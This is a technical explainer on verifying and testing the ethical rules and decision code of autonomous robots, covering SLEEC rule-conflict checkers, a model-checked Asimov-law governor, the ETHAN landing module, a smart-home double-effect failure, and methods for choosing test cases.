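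| Alarm sounds at minute | Call due between minutes | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | Conflict | Conflict | Can call after minute 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | Conflict | Conflict | Can call after minute 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Conflict | Can call after minute 3 | Can call at once |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | Can call after minute 4 | Can call after minute 3 | Can call at once |

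Calinescu and colleagues write that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. This window is too wide under either ban, unless they mean only that the ALMI robot can't call immediately. Even under the four-minute ban, if the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot still has almost a minute in which it can call and obey both rules.

Any ban shorter than two minutes removes the conflict for alarms that sound after the fall, and Calinescu and colleagues choose one minute. The conflict can still occur if the alarm sounds before the fall and ALMI delays its call. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00:00, which gives ALMI until 12:02:00 to call. If ALMI has not called when the user falls and refuses help at 12:01:30, the one-minute ban lasts until 12:02:30, past the deadline. This is a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition, and the events occur in the same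 order as in their curtain example. ALMI could have avoided it by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but the fire rule doesn't require that. An even shorter ban would make the conflict rarer but would not remove it.

Giving fire priority over a refusal would work whichever happened first. Calinescu and colleagues do this in their description of the robot in operation, where a smoke alarm overrides the ban. But their revised rules do not include this priority, so a checker given only those rules can't take it into account.

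Even when there is no fire, the ban on ALMI calling for help against the user's wishes now lasts one minute instead of four. The repair removes a contradiction partly by giving up some of the autonomy the ban was meant to protect, so it should have the approval of the people who wrote the rule.

### Checking pairs of rules and whole rule sets

Two sets of tools automate this work. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a process algebra (a mathematical notation for describing how systems act and interact step by step) in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. It then runs a model checker, a program that searches every state of a model for violations of a stated property. Getir Yaman and colleagues introduced SLEECVAL, the forerunner of SLEEC-TK, in 2023.

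SLEEC-TK compares rules two at a time. A pair conflicts if no robot could always obey both, and is redundant if obeying one always means obeying the other. A person would struggle to do this by hand, since the 39 rules in one version of ALMI's rule set make 741 pairs. When the tool finds a conflict, it gives a counterexample that most lawyers couldn't read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) shows one for two rules about a fall. It lists the fall, two identical readings of the emergency level and a string of tocks, and the reader has to work out that the robot was both required and forbidden to call.

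LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built around their satisfiability checker, checks all the rules together. It can find the redundant curtain rule, which follows from two other rules only when they are combined. It also checks for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness. When it proves that no suitable trace exists, it uses the proof to highlight the parts of the rules responsible. Given "when A then B within 10 minutes" and "when A and P then B within 20 minutes", it highlights the shared trigger, the response and the deadlines, but not P, because the second rule is redundant for any condition P.

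LEGOS-SLEEC can report no situational conflicts when some exist. It looks for a rule that comes into force when other rules already block the response it requires, for example because bans cover the whole period in which the response is due. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses "transitive" situational conflicts, in which no response is blocked in this way.

Feng and colleagues did not compare the two methods' detection rates because the methods define some faults differently. Calinescu and colleagues regard the methods as complementary. Process algebra also lets engineers compare the same rules with a model of the robot's design. In *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) apply the whole process to a dressing robot, from drafting the rules to checking the design.

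### What checking found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including a drone that looks for tree diseases, a robot that helps people dress, a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention, and ALMI. Eight of the paper's authors wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. A separate group of authors developed the tool. The rule writers produced 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system, and reviewed them by hand before anybody ran the tool.

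Checking each system on a laptop took 21 to 49 seconds according to the paper's text, and 20.3 to 46 seconds according to its table. The rule writers then decided whether each reported issue was relevant or spurious.

| Issue | Relevant | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
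| Total | 68 | 6 |

The exact number of issues is uncertain. The abstract reports 62 rather than 68. Subtracting the six spurious issues would account for the difference, but the table already counts them separately, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its record of repairs covers 63 issues, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules.

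The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence that the tool is useful, because they remained after a careful review by people who knew the rules. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so it would arise only in narrow circumstances. The driver-monitoring system had eight and ALMI had three. Feng and colleagues think the manual review explains why no vacuous conflicts were left, and an older tool, AutoCheck, also found none. The writers said they would rather have skipped the review and used LEGOS-SLEEC from the start, saving at least ten hours.

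More than half of the relevant issues were cases of insufficiency, which the writers found harder to judge. For example, they had to discuss whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors monitoring their health. The checker could show that the rules allowed this, but deciding whether they should is a matter for validation, and a patient might decide differently from a safety analyst.

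The people who wrote the rules also helped write the paper, so their praise is limited evidence that the tool is useful. The evaluation also had no list of known faults to check the results against, so it can't show how many faults LEGOS-SLEEC missed. Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the tool's reports, which had listed the value of every measure at every moment, and tested the new version with four people. All four resolved issues faster with the new version, but they used each version on a different system, and the new one also had autocomplete.

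### Repairing the rules

In Feng and colleagues' study, 60% of the repairs added a rule, 23% refined an existing one, 10% deleted a rule and 7% merged rules. The writers asked for a tool that would also suggest repairs.

Kleijwegt and colleagues built SLEEC-LLM, a tool that gives a language model the rules, their formal translation, the counterexample and a description of the robot. The model returns an explanation in ordinary language and two suggested repairs. To test the tool, the researchers planted inconsistencies in the rules for ALMI and the forest drone, then gave the rules to two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair one system's rules with the model's help and 25 minutes to repair the other system's rules without it.

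| Rules | Help from the model | Faults resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ALMI | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

The average time per repair fell by 63%. This is encouraging but weak evidence because there were only two groups. Both groups had the model's help in their first task, so they may have been more tired in the second, though also more practiced. Participants liked the explanations but reported syntax errors in the suggested rules.

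The study also counted a conflict as resolved once the checker no longer found it. The model may propose deleting one of the two rules, which would meet that criterion. If the model proposed deleting ALMI's fire rule, the conflict with the fall rule would disappear, but nothing would require a call when the smoke alarm sounds. A better measure would be whether the people who wanted the original rules accept the new ones.

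That requires knowing why each rule is there. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) links each rule to a goal and, where it serves one, to a value such as autonomy. The researchers tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict when a patient changed her consent to partial monitoring while the network was tracking her vital signs outdoors. Her new consent ruled out the tracking, but stopping it would have defeated the goal of monitoring her. When the conflict is described as one between consent and monitoring, a doctor and a patient can discuss it without reading the rules. The researchers have shown that the approach works on one system, but not yet that it leads to better agreements.

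### What the formulas leave out

LEGOS-SLEEC treats the names of events and measures as symbols without meaning, so it can miss conflicts that are obvious to a person. In their paper on language models, Feng and colleagues give the rules "when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications" and "when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning". A muted robot can't deliver a warning, but the checker finds no conflict because it treats the two events as unrelated.

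RAINCOAT uses a language model to suggest how events and measures are related. For example, GPT-4 correctly suggested that muting and warning contradict each other. The model can also suggest that one event implies another, as drinking water implies drinking liquid, or that one must come first, as closing a door comes before locking it. A program then removes logically inconsistent suggestions, and people who know the system review the rest. The review matters because a false relation can still be consistent with the others. If the model wrongly suggested that ALMI can't speak to the user while calling for help, the checker would report conflicts that don't exist.

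Detecting over-restrictive rules also depends on knowledge that the rules may leave out. Calinescu and colleagues report that the whole-set method reveals the problem with ALMI's original fall rule, which forbids a call for someone who is unconscious. For this to work, somebody first had to state that the robot should be able to call for such a person, and somebody had to know that an unconscious person can't assent, which the original rule doesn't say. The stated purpose also needs a time limit, because the ban lapses after four minutes. Without a limit, a trace in which ALMI calls at minute five would satisfy the purpose.

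Checking for insufficiency also depends on people, because the checker can examine only the concerns they have listed. All 38 relevant cases in the evaluation began with a concern that somebody had written down. If nobody thinks of a fall during a power cut, the checker will not flag it. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable set of circumstances, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

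A rule set can also be wrong without containing contradictions. Suppose ALMI had only one rule, "when HumanOnFloor then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes". There would be no other rule for it to conflict with or repeat, so the checker would flag it only if somebody had listed calling for help after a fall as one of the robot's purposes. Logic also can't show that four minutes is too long to leave an injured person on the floor. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge that from what happens to people who fall.

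## Proving properties of the decision code

Even if a set of rules is consistent, the program that applies it may contain mistakes. An ordinary test runs the program on only some inputs. Formal verification uses logic to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input the model allows. The best-developed examples for ethical modules apply model checking, the kind of search that SLEEC-TK runs on rules, to the code that makes the decision.

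The ethical module is a more promising target for exhaustive checking than the whole robot. It receives a few facts and returns a choice, and in many designs engineers can separate it from the rest of the system. Nobody could search every state of the robot, because positions and speeds vary continuously.

### A governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a governor that ranks a robot's possible tasks by Asimov's three laws. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans, and the third requires it to protect itself. Each law applies only where it doesn't conflict with a higher one. The researchers chose these laws because they are well known and straightforward, and don't recommend them as a code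 of ethics.

The robot shares an arena with another robot that stands in for a human. For each task, a simulation predicts how close the human will come to a dangerous object, how close the robot will get to the place it has orders to reach, and how close the robot will come to danger. The governor then compares the tasks in pairs, first on the human's safety, then on the orders if safety is equal, and then on the robot's own danger if both are equal. Two tasks count as equal on a criterion if both are good enough, such as when both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from the danger. If the tasks are equal on all three, the governor chooses the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, because the robot might fall over. Otherwise it chooses the task that gets the robot into position earlier, which leaves a margin for errors in the prediction.

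A model checker can't try every possible distance, so Bremner and colleagues have it supply the results of the comparisons: better, worse or equal. Their tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), works on a model of the governor that a translator builds from the Python code. With two tasks, the search runs roughly as follows:

1. AJPF tells the governor that task 1 is better under all three laws.
2. The governor chooses a task, and AJPF checks the choice against the stated property.
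3. AJPF goes back to the last comparison, changes the answer to "task 2 is better", and lets the governor choose again. Then it tries "equal".
4. After trying all three answers there, it goes back one comparison further and changes that one, and so on until no combination is left.

If a choice breaks the property, AJPF reports the sequence of answers that led to that choice. Bremner and colleagues describe the method as a kind of exhaustive testing.

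The paper doesn't give the number of combinations, but three possible answers under each of three laws make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

| Human's safety | Orders | Robot's safety | Combinations | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task is better | Any | Any | 18 | First law |
| Equal | One task is better | Any | 6 | Second law |
| Equal | Equal | One task is better | 2 | Third law |
| Equal | Equal | Equal | 1 | Walking distance or waiting time |

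Walking distance and waiting time can each favour either task, and the human may or may not be close to danger, so there are 27 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. AJPF recorded more states than this, 1,192, because a single run passes through several. It checked each property in less than a minute.

Three tasks make three pairs, which gives 27³ = 19,683 combinations under the laws and about 2.5 million with the remaining inputs. Bremner and colleagues stopped this search after a week. Many of the combinations were impossible. For example, if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 3 can't be safer than task 1. When the researchers set AJPF to skip such inconsistent answers, it finished in 64 to 77 hours per property, with 1,708,076 states.

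### What the Asimov proof says

Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each law. Suppose the governor chooses task 1 over task 2. Then:

- task 2 is not safer for the human;
- if task 2 would follow the human's orders better, task 1 is safer for the human;
- if task 2 would be safer for the robot, task 1 is better for the human or follows the orders better.

All three properties held, so the governor sacrifices a lower law only for the sake of a higher one. But a governor that never chose anything would also have all three, because each applies only after a choice. The researchers added a fourth property, that the governor eventually chooses some task. This property failed quickly when AJPF could give circular answers, because the governor then found no best task and chose none. It held once the researchers excluded circular answers, and they gave informal proofs that real distances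 can't produce such answers.

A proof also depends on the exact formula, and the published formulas appear to contain mistakes. In the paper, "task1 ≺ task2" means that task 1 is the better one. Under that definition, the formula for the first law means that the chosen task is never better for the human than the alternative, which is close to the opposite of the explanation in the text. The three formulas also refer to a belief called current_plan, but the governor's rules create one called current_task. A checker that took those names literally would never find the condition satisfied, so it would report the formulas as true whatever the governor did. These may only be printing errors. Bremner and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof can check which formulas AJPF ran.

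Another gap is that AJPF had checked at most three tasks, while the laboratory robot compared five when it had to save a human: walking to either of two objects, or to one of three points on the human's path. Five tasks make ten pairs and about 200 trillion combinations under the laws alone, far too many for this method. The two-task check covers most of this gap if the code compares tasks only in pairs, because a task that beats four others must beat each of them singly, and the check already covers every such comparison.

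### An aircraft looking for somewhere to land

The Asimov proof shows that the code respects the order of the laws, but not that anyone would want that order. To address this, Dennis and Fisher suggest taking a scenario in which people agree on the right action and checking that the system always chooses it. Their example, from *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing.

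A planner proposes plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. The ethical module, ETHAN, then selects the plan that violates the fewest and least serious principles. The aircraft has four principles, listed from most to least serious to violate: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property.

| Plan | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Land in an empty field | None |
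| Land on an empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Land in a field containing people | Do not harm people |

The researchers had the model checker try every combination of available plans. They checked that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available, and they checked similar conditions for the other plans. Four plans make 15 combinations, excluding the case with no plans. Under the stated principles, the aircraft should choose the empty field in eight of them, the road or the power lines in six, and the people only in the one with no alternative.

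This small check is useful because it would reveal a ranking that somebody had entered in reverse, but it would not reveal a distinction that the principles leave out. ETHAN ranks the road and the power lines equally because both put property at risk. In two of the 15 combinations these are its best options and it has to choose between them, although a pilot or an electricity company might strongly prefer one.

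### The smart home that would not evacuate

The smart home classified evacuating people from a fire in the dark as impermissible because the principle itself, as its programmers had encoded it, gave the wrong result. Dennis and Fisher had tried to verify that the house would evacuate people in every fire, day or night. Their published model is small enough to work through by hand.

The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The model links these actions to their consequences through four mechanisms:

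| Consequence | Occurs when |
|---|---|
| Lights are on | The house turns them on |
| People can see | The lights are on, or it is daylight |
| People leave the house | The house attempts an evacuation and people can see |
| People are safe | They leave the house, or there is no danger in it |

The model assigns a value of −1 to the lights being on and +10 to people being safe. It also lists what each action is meant to achieve. Turning on the lights is meant to result in the lights being on, and attempting an evacuation is meant to make people leave.

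The principle of double effect allows an action only if it meets five conditions. The fourth involves causation, and the program treats X as a cause of Y if both happen and Y would not have happened without X.

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition for the failure. The results below, which are not theirs, come from applying all five conditions to the house turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation at night. They depend on the assumptions that a fire means danger in the house, that anything without a listed value counts as 0, and that both intended consequences matter when the house does both things. The last column shows the results with Dennis and Fisher's tentative repair, which moves the −1 from the lights to the use of electricity.

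| Condition | Model as published | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | Pass: value 0 | Pass: value 0 |
| 2. No intended consequence is bad | Fail: lights on, −1 | Pass: lights on, 0 |
| 3. Some intended consequence is good | Fail: lights on, −1; people leave, 0 | Fail: both 0 |
| 4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one | Fail: without the lights, nobody reaches safety | Pass: using electricity doesn't cause anything else |
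| 5. The consequences are good on balance | Pass: 10 − 1 = 9 | Pass: 10 − 1 = 9 |

The diagnosis is right about the fourth condition, but the published model also fails the second and third, and the repair fixes only the second. To satisfy the third, the model would also have to list people's safety among the intended consequences of evacuating. The only intended consequence it lists now is that people leave, which has no positive value. Dennis and Fisher call the published model a simplified version, so the full one may have satisfied the second and third conditions.

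The second condition is also stated in two different ways. The text says an intended consequence must have a value of at least zero, but the formula requires a value greater than zero. Under the formula, even the repaired house would take no action, because people leaving and the lights being on both have a value of exactly zero.

The house has no better option. If it only turns on the lights, the balance is −1. If it attempts an evacuation in the dark, nobody can leave and the balance is 0. Doing nothing also gives 0. All three fail the fifth condition, so the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. The researchers built the house in a system called Juno, where an agent with no permissible action does nothing by default, according to Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. This default may be suitable when the house is deciding whether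 to turn on a games console, but it is the worst one available in a fire.

A fire drill at noon could easily have missed the problem. If safety counts as an intended consequence, the house can evacuate people in daylight without operating the lights. No bad consequence occurs, and all five conditions hold. The fault appears only when a fire happens in the dark, so it helps to check every combination of background facts.

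Other moral theories lead to a different decision with the same numbers. A utilitarian house compares totals, and 9 is more than 0 or −1, so it turns on the lights and evacuates. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues gave Juno a utilitarian agent and a Kantian one, and proved for both that the house evacuates if there is a fire. The Kantian agent rejects an action that uses somebody only as a means. For example, it won't turn on the games console to keep the children quiet while a parent watches television, but it will if the parent is wrapping the children's presents, because the children then benefit from the goal. Their model already assigned the −1 to the electricity consumed, as the later repair does.

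They proved that whenever the house believes there is a fire, it will eventually attempt to evacuate. This property is weaker than it sounds. It sets no deadline, so an attempt an hour later would count. An attempt would also count if nobody could see well enough to leave. ALMI's fall rule is stricter about timing because it has a four-minute limit.

The smart home is also why Dennis and Fisher don't treat stakeholders' approval of a model as enough. Someone who approves the model line by line may not notice how the lines combine with the fourth condition. It would be better to show stakeholders a list of situations and what the house would do in each. They would surely object to the entry "fire at night: stay inside". Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system which keeps learning its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change, and give a warning if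 the new values seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

### Comparing a model with one that experts wrote

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation...* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) proposes a more detailed form of expert review. Experts write their own reference model, and the researchers compare the system with it.

In their case study, a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It chooses based on the risk of physical harm, which it estimates from the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so an illness can be "severe" to a degree of 0.9. Each rule also has a confidence factor between 0 and 1. The method calculates a conclusion's degree of truth by multiplying that of the rule's least true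 condition by the confidence factor.

To verify their 12 rules, Dyoub and Lisi turned them into a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from facts through rules to conclusions. They looked for missing links, contradictions, loops and duplicate rules, and found none. The SLEEC tools run similar checks.

Validation against the experts' model showed that the robot's model had no factor for the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine, and no rule that used such a factor. The original robot would accept a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low. The experts wanted it to try again later if missing the medicine could cause long-term harm.

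After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi tested the model on two reference cases. In one, the experts expected "high risk" to be true to a degree above 0.70, and the model gave 0.72. In the other, a patient had a moderately severe illness, a good mental condition and moderate long-term consequences. The experts expected "try again later" to exceed 0.70, but the model gave 0.64, so it failed that case.

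The second result is probably worse than reported. The 0.64 is the degree to which the risk is low, and the method should then multiply it by 0.8, the confidence factor of the rule that chooses the action, which gives about 0.51. Even if every fact about the patient were completely true, "try again later" could reach only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient could meet the experts' expectation, so either the experts have to lower it or the programmers have to change the confidence factors.

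The method succeeded in finding a missing factor, but in a single, deliberately simple example, and Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the part that estimates risk. The reference model also limits what the comparison can find. Dyoub and Lisi name respect for the patient's autonomy as one of the duties at stake, but neither model has an input for it. If the experts have also overlooked a factor, the two models will match and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

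### What a proof takes for granted

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues claim that ETHAN chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The claim therefore depends on which plans are available and what ETHAN believes. If the planner labels a road as empty when a cyclist is on it, ETHAN could land there and hit the cyclist, and the proof would still be correct because it concerns what the program does with the label.

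Researchers have mostly avoided the problem of getting the facts right. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main implementations and found that the case studies either used very simple ways of interpreting the surroundings or supplied the facts ready-made. It mentions Ronald Arkin and colleagues' governor for autonomous weapons, meant to keep the use of force within the laws of war. Arkin's team explicitly assumed that the weapon could tell targets apart accurately.

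The thresholds that turn measurements into facts can cause the same problem. The Asimov governor treats two tasks as equally safe if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. If somebody entered 0.5 metres instead, by mistake or on purpose, a task that leaves the human 0.6 metres away would count as equal to one that leaves her 2 metres away, even though anything within a metre counts as danger in Bremner and colleagues' arena. The governor would then go on to the second law and follow orders. AJPF's result would not change, because AJPF receives only the word "equal".

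Predictions may also be wrong. The simulation assumes that a human walks in a straight line towards some object and doesn't know which objects are dangerous. If she does know and was about to stop, the robot disobeys an order and gets in her way unnecessarily. Bremner and colleagues tested the governor with two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which played the human. The simulation's predicted travel times were wrong, so in one trial the robot reached the human from the side instead of in front. It still stopped her, because the governor re-evaluated its options about once a second and the safety distance allowed for some error. The researchers describe one representative trial for each of five situations, which shows that the design can cope with such errors but not how often it would. Cameras tracked both robots, and the experimenters had specified which object was dangerous, so the trials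 did not test how the governor would get this information itself.

The proof also doesn't cover options that never reach the governor. Bremner and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a planner. If every proposed task would leave the human in danger, the planner suggests three points on her path where the robot could intercept her. But every task in this system is a place to walk to, so the robot never considers calling out a warning. The researchers accept that their method is unlikely to generate the best plans, even in this simple arena.

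Finally, AJPF examines a model of the code, which may differ from the code itself. In earlier work, members of the same group had found it hard to extract an accurate model from Python that was tightly embedded in a larger program, so they wrote the new governor in a restricted style that a translator can handle. Bremner and colleagues also point to a way to monitor some of the assumptions during operation. Engineers write the assumptions down once, and a tool produces both the inputs for the model checker and a monitor for the running robot. If the monitor detects a violated assumption, it can report that the proof no longer applies.

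### One robot and two people in danger

An older experiment shows more clearly how much these assumptions can matter. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu used small, simple robots called e-pucks. One had to reach a target without falling into a hole. One or two others stood in for people and headed for the hole. They would turn aside to avoid a collision, so the first robot could save them by getting in their way. It simulated each possible move and scored the results with a weighted sum that accounted for its distance from the target and the danger to itself and the others.

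Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) report in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the robot succeeded every time when one person was in danger. With two people in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved nobody in about 42%. The paper gives only percentages, but the smallest number of runs that would produce 58% and 9% after rounding is 33. In that case, the robot would have saved both people in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14.

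The outcome depended on small differences in how the runs began, such as which person moved first, and on whether the robot had time to reach both. In at least one run, the robot seems to have been unable to choose between the two people. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a recording in which it saves neither, "with really great dithering". He calls the robot "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that it is ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept.

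A robot can dither without making a wrong decision at any single moment. Suppose Ana is slightly closer to the hole, so the robot turns towards her. A second later, Ben is closer, and the robot turns towards him. Each choice is the best one at the time, but both people fall in. A proof that every decision follows the rules would not rule this out.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote a new version of the decision component and had AJPF supply four actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. They checked all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations and proved that the component selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would do so too. The new version ranked outcomes in a fixed order, whereas the physical robot had used the weighted sum,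 so strictly the proof was about a different program. The researchers also note that their simulation predicts only one action ahead, so it can't detect a move that would leave the robot with only bad choices.

They also tried to verify whole episodes, from the start until the robot reached its target. This required a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could jump to any square in one step, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and one of the people. The researchers then used another program, PRISM, to calculate that one person never fell in and the other fell in 71.9% of the time.

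| Outcome with two people in danger | Physical robots | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person saved | About 58% | 100% |
| Both saved | 9% | 28.1% |
| Neither saved | About 42% | 0% |

PRISM's two results imply that the robot on the grid always saves somebody, but the physical robot saved nobody in about two runs out of five. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the crude model, in which the robot could cross the whole grid in a single step and so always had time to reach at least one person. The problem that caused the physical robot to fail therefore never arose on the grid. PRISM's calculation may be correct for the grid, but someone who had seen only that result would have expected the physical robot to be far safer than it was.

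## Choosing test cases that reach the edge cases

Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If a computer takes a tenth of a second to test a governor in one situation, testing them all takes 29 hours. With ten more conditions, it takes almost three and a half years. A physical robot that takes five minutes per test would need ten years for the twenty-condition case alone. The nine real rule sets that Feng and colleagues checked used between 20 and 33 measures each, and a measure such as room temperature can have far more than two values.

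Timing and order increase the number of possible situations. Six events can happen in 720 different orders, and ALMI's original fall and fire rules conflict only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. A model checker can check every situation in a program as small as the Asimov governor with two or three tasks. For larger programs, testers have to choose a small share of the possible situations, and whether they find the edge cases depends on which ones they choose.

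### One rule with two readings

The rehabilitation robot's rule for a resting patient, which De Sanctis and colleagues call S2, is small enough to test completely. When the patient rests during training time, the robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise. The rule's three "unless" clauses concern, in order, too few repetitions, earlier encouragement and physical problems from the exercises.

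When the trigger holds, the three conditions give eight situations. The comparison below, which is not in the paper, applies the two possible readings of "unless" to each situation.

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problems | Each clause counts only if the one before it is true | The last true clause wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
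| No | No | Yes | **Next exercise** | **Suspend, alert nurse** |
| No | Yes | No | **Next exercise** | **Ask patient** |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Next exercise** | **Suspend, alert nurse** |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | No | Yes | **Encourage** | **Suspend, alert nurse** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask patient | Ask patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse | Suspend, alert nurse |

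The readings differ in the four situations in bold. In one, the patient finishes her repetitions with a hurt knee. In another, she stops early because of the pain, and on the first reading the robot encourages her to continue.

The paper's prose can be read either way, because it describes the robot as evaluating the clauses from top to bottom, with the last one taking priority. The formal model uses the first, nested reading, which De Sanctis and colleagues took from Troquard and colleagues. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention "a possible alternative" bracketing, which gives the second reading.

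Their own example does not show the difference between the two readings. The robot opens the curtains by default and also opens them for a highly distressed user, so both readings give the same result whether or not she is dressed and whether or not she is distressed. A tester could check every situation in the example without noticing that there are two readings to choose between.

Neither reading suits the whole rule set. Rule S5 covers a patient with diabetes who is not ready for her meal. The robot reminds her to eat, unless she is asleep (wake her gently), unless she is in REM sleep (let her sleep and inform the nurse), unless she is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar (alert the nurse). On the first reading, the robot alerts the nurse to that risk only if the patient is in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake just gets the reminder. The second reading looks safer here but does worse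 on rule S6. Under S6, the robot delivers the planned meal, unless the patient wants something outside her diet (explain why she should keep to it, and deliver the planned meal), unless her training results allow a different food or she is particularly distressed (deliver a different food that the diet permits). On the second reading, a distressed patient who was happy with the planned meal gets something else. The drafters would have to choose a reading for each rule, or move an urgent condition out of the chain into its own rule.

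De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the mission software, but in their design, an action that the ethical rules require overrides whatever the robot had already planned. A tester should therefore also check that "show the next exercise" can't override the mission software's decision to stop.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) avoid "unless" by rewriting rules as a series of "if" and "else if" statements. In their version of the curtain rule, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; else, if she is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; else, it opens them. The wording is no longer ambiguous, but it omits the user's request, which they presumably take for granted. A programmer who copied the rule literally would build a robot that opens the curtains for every dressed user, and only a test without a request would show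 this.

### Choosing values and combinations

Five common methods for choosing test cases start from different information, and so they miss different faults.

| Method | What the tester supplies | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | The thresholds in the rules | Cases at, just below and just above each threshold | Faults that need a combination of inputs |
| t-way coverage | A list of inputs and their values | A small set containing every combination of values of any t inputs | Faults that need more than t inputs, or an input missing from the list |
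| Condition coverage | The program's code | Cases in which each condition changes a decision | Conditions missing from the code |
| Property-based testing | A property that should always hold | Random cases, and a simplified version of any failure | Rare combinations, and faults that the property allows |
| Search-based generation | A score for how close a case comes to a failure | Cases with better and better scores | Faults that don't affect the score until they occur |

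Boundary values are worth testing because programmers easily confuse "more than" with "at least". In the rehabilitation robot's model, the code treats a room as too warm at 26 degrees or more, while the comment beside it reads "Above 26 Celsius". Tests at 20 and 30 degrees would give the same results under either condition, and only a test at exactly 26 would show the difference. Time limits have boundaries too. A test of the one-minute rest in rule S2 would fail on the humanoid prototype because, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not yet implement time limits.

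For combinations, testers use t-way coverage. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, or 760 in all. Every test covers 190 of these at once, so eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 760. This saving is the method's great attraction, but rule S2 shows how it can mislead. Suppose the tester treats the trigger as a fourth input. The following five tests then contain every combination of values of any two inputs:

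| Trigger holds | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problems | Result on both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Next exercise |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend, alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | No | Nothing required |
| No | No | Yes | No | Nothing required |
| No | No | No | Yes | Nothing required |

The two readings of the rule agree on all five tests because three of them never trigger it. Three-way coverage always exposes the difference, because it must include a test where the trigger holds, the patient has done enough repetitions and she has already had encouragement. The readings differ on that test whether or not she is in pain.

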